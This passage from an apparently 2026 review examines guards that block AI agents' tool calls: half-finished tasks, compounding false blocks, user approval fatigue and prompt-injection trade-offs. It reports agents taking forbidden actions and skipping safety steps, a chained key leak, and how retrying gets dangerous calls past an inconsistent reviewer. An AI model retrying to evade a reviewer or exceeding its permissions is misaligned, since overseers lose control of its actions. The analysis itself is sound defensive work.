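The guard then filtered three other models as they drove, and each had a higher success rate with it than with the alternatives. One alternative stopped the run when it detected danger. It had the fewest failures, but only because the simulation ended before the crash, and no more cars reached the goal than without a filter. Adding a recovery policy to this filter hardly helped, because the filter checked only whether the next move would cause a crash. It therefore reacted too late, like the filter that lets a car coast until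 1 m from the wall.

In a shopping task, the agent could remove up to five items to bring a cart under $50. The guard succeeded with seven of eight carts, the same model before training with five, and GPT-4o with seven. Eight carts are too few to show which is better. In the last task, the guard advised a simulated human driver and raised safe arrivals from 44.9% to 64.2%. The researchers had told the guard the correct steering action, so the task tested only whether it could word the advice convincingly.

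The method needs a simulator that shows the real outcome of each action. Engineers can write one for a steering wheel or a shopping cart, but rarely for a company's customers, payment systems and email. Most tool calls therefore have no equivalent of the stopping-distance formula, so they have no provable safe set or verified fallback. Even with a simulator, the guard detected only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery would fail.

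On the other hand, many software agents can wait, unlike a moving car. Refusal is a reasonable fallback for an agent that has not yet changed anything.

### When stopping halfway is worse

Once an agent has started making changes, blocking a later tool call can leave them half-finished. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a trip. It can cancel the flight hold for a refund and the hotel for a fee, but it cannot take back the confirmation email. If a filter blocks the hotel booking after the email has gone out, the traveller has a confirmation for a room that was never booked.

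Blocking a clean-up step can also create a hazard. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where an agent decrypts a backup into a temporary file to restore missing invoices, and must then delete the file. A filter that allows the decryption but blocks the deletion leaves customers' financial records readable. Agents often omit such steps even without a filter. Feng and colleagues found that one model omitted a required safety step in 57% of the coding runs where its program worked and took a forbidden action in 30% of them, as judged by another language model.

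Suppose a task takes ten calls. Finishing is worth 10, never starting is worth 0, and stopping partway is worth −50. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of calls and every block ends the task, the agent finishes 90.4% of the time and stops partway 8.6% of the time. The average value drops from 10 to about 4.8. If the filter could check all ten calls before the first one ran, with the same error rate, a false block would only prevent the task from starting, and the average would be about 9.

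*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comes close to this. The agent works on a copy of its files, and outgoing messages wait in a queue until the software has checked the task as a whole. Checking the whole task also reveals problems that no single call shows. For example, an agent investigating a fault may read a log that contains a password-like key, summarise the log, and post the summary to a staff channel. Each step looks routine, but together they leak the key. In 45 risky workflows, the system stopped every violation before it took effect, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. The system can undo changes to local files, but it can't undo a message it has already released. It also can't hold back every message if the agent needs a reply to the first one before continuing.

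### How false blocks add up

If a filter wrongly blocks a share p of harmless calls, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in n calls is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a rate of 1%, this interrupts a 50-call task about 39% of the time. The table adds the two error rates from Claude Code:

| False-block rate | 10 calls | 50 calls | 500 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4% | 18% | 87% |
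| 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | 99% | almost 100% |

A blocked call doesn't always end the task. If the agent finds another route after four of every seven blocks, as in the OpenAI snapshot, the chance that a 1% error rate halts a 50-call task falls from 39% to 19%. According to Anthropic, a false block in Claude Code usually requires only one retry. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer in Cursor, another coding tool, blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, but only about 7% of conversations include an interruption for the user.

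Real errors are correlated. The guard that blocked 50 calls in a row made the same mistake each time, so retrying did not help. Correlated errors affect fewer tasks than the formula predicts, but the affected tasks may never finish.

Inconsistent verdicts cause a different problem. Gomes and McPeak looked for cases that their reviewer would allow six times and block four times. An agent can get a call past such a reviewer by retrying, whether the call is harmless or dangerous. If a filter misses 17% of dangerous calls and its verdicts are independent, an agent that tries a dangerous call up to three times will get it through 43% of the time. This is one reason to limit how many denials an agent can receive.

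### Asking a person

Handing the decision to the user works only if the user reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. The company also commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers in which one request per session contained an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

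The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Still, a user who takes over after several denials may be a weaker check than the filter. The user's main advantage over the filter is knowing whether they wanted the action.

### Harm prevented and tasks lost

A filter that blocks every call prevents all the harm that tool calls can do, so a low rate of successful attacks means little by itself. *CT0* (2026) reports both sides for an agent facing prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read:

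| Guard | Successful attacks, out of 64 | Ordinary tasks completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 23 |
| S1 | 4 | 13 |
| S2 | 2 | 22 |

The S1 guard prevented 12 attacks, but the agent completed 10 fewer ordinary tasks. The S2 guard prevented more attacks with a loss of only one task, so S1's larger loss came from poor decisions about what to block and was not necessary to prevent attacks. A third guard, which matched fixed text patterns, stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 without a guard.

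Sankar and colleagues found a much larger loss when they tested their filter on seven of the 14 fields in a second benchmark. The filter cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the completion rate for legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. This was mainly because they had given the agent permission to read records but not to change them. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely require changes, completion stayed at about 75% while the success rate of attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The filter also has no effect on harm from the agent's written replies, such as wrong medical advice.

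Some legitimate tasks are hard to tell apart from attacks. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) describes a guard that failed on a request to summarise an article from a staff channel and send it to a colleague, and attributes the failure to the task's similarity to an attack that posts all messages to a channel for leaked data.

### Training agents with the filter on

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a language-model agent by reinforcement learning while a filter blocked its tool calls. Pandya and colleagues, *StepGuard* (2026), and *ToolSafe* (2026) all trained the guard and left the agents unchanged.

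Others have trained the agent without a filter. *AgentLTL* (2026) rewards an agent for following a procedure as well as for correct answers, and the agent improved at both during training. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) trains agents to decide whether to retry, switch tools, use a riskier tool or give up when a call fails. It penalizes them most for using a risky tool before trying an ordinary one. This is close to learning how to respond to a block, except that it can make sense to retry a failed call but not a correctly denied one.

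With tool calls, it would at least be clear which action to record, because the agent's text contains the call it proposed, followed by the denial, and no other call runs in its place. But if the reward depended only on finishing the task, and a block only made the agent retry once, the agent would have little reason to stop proposing dangerous calls.
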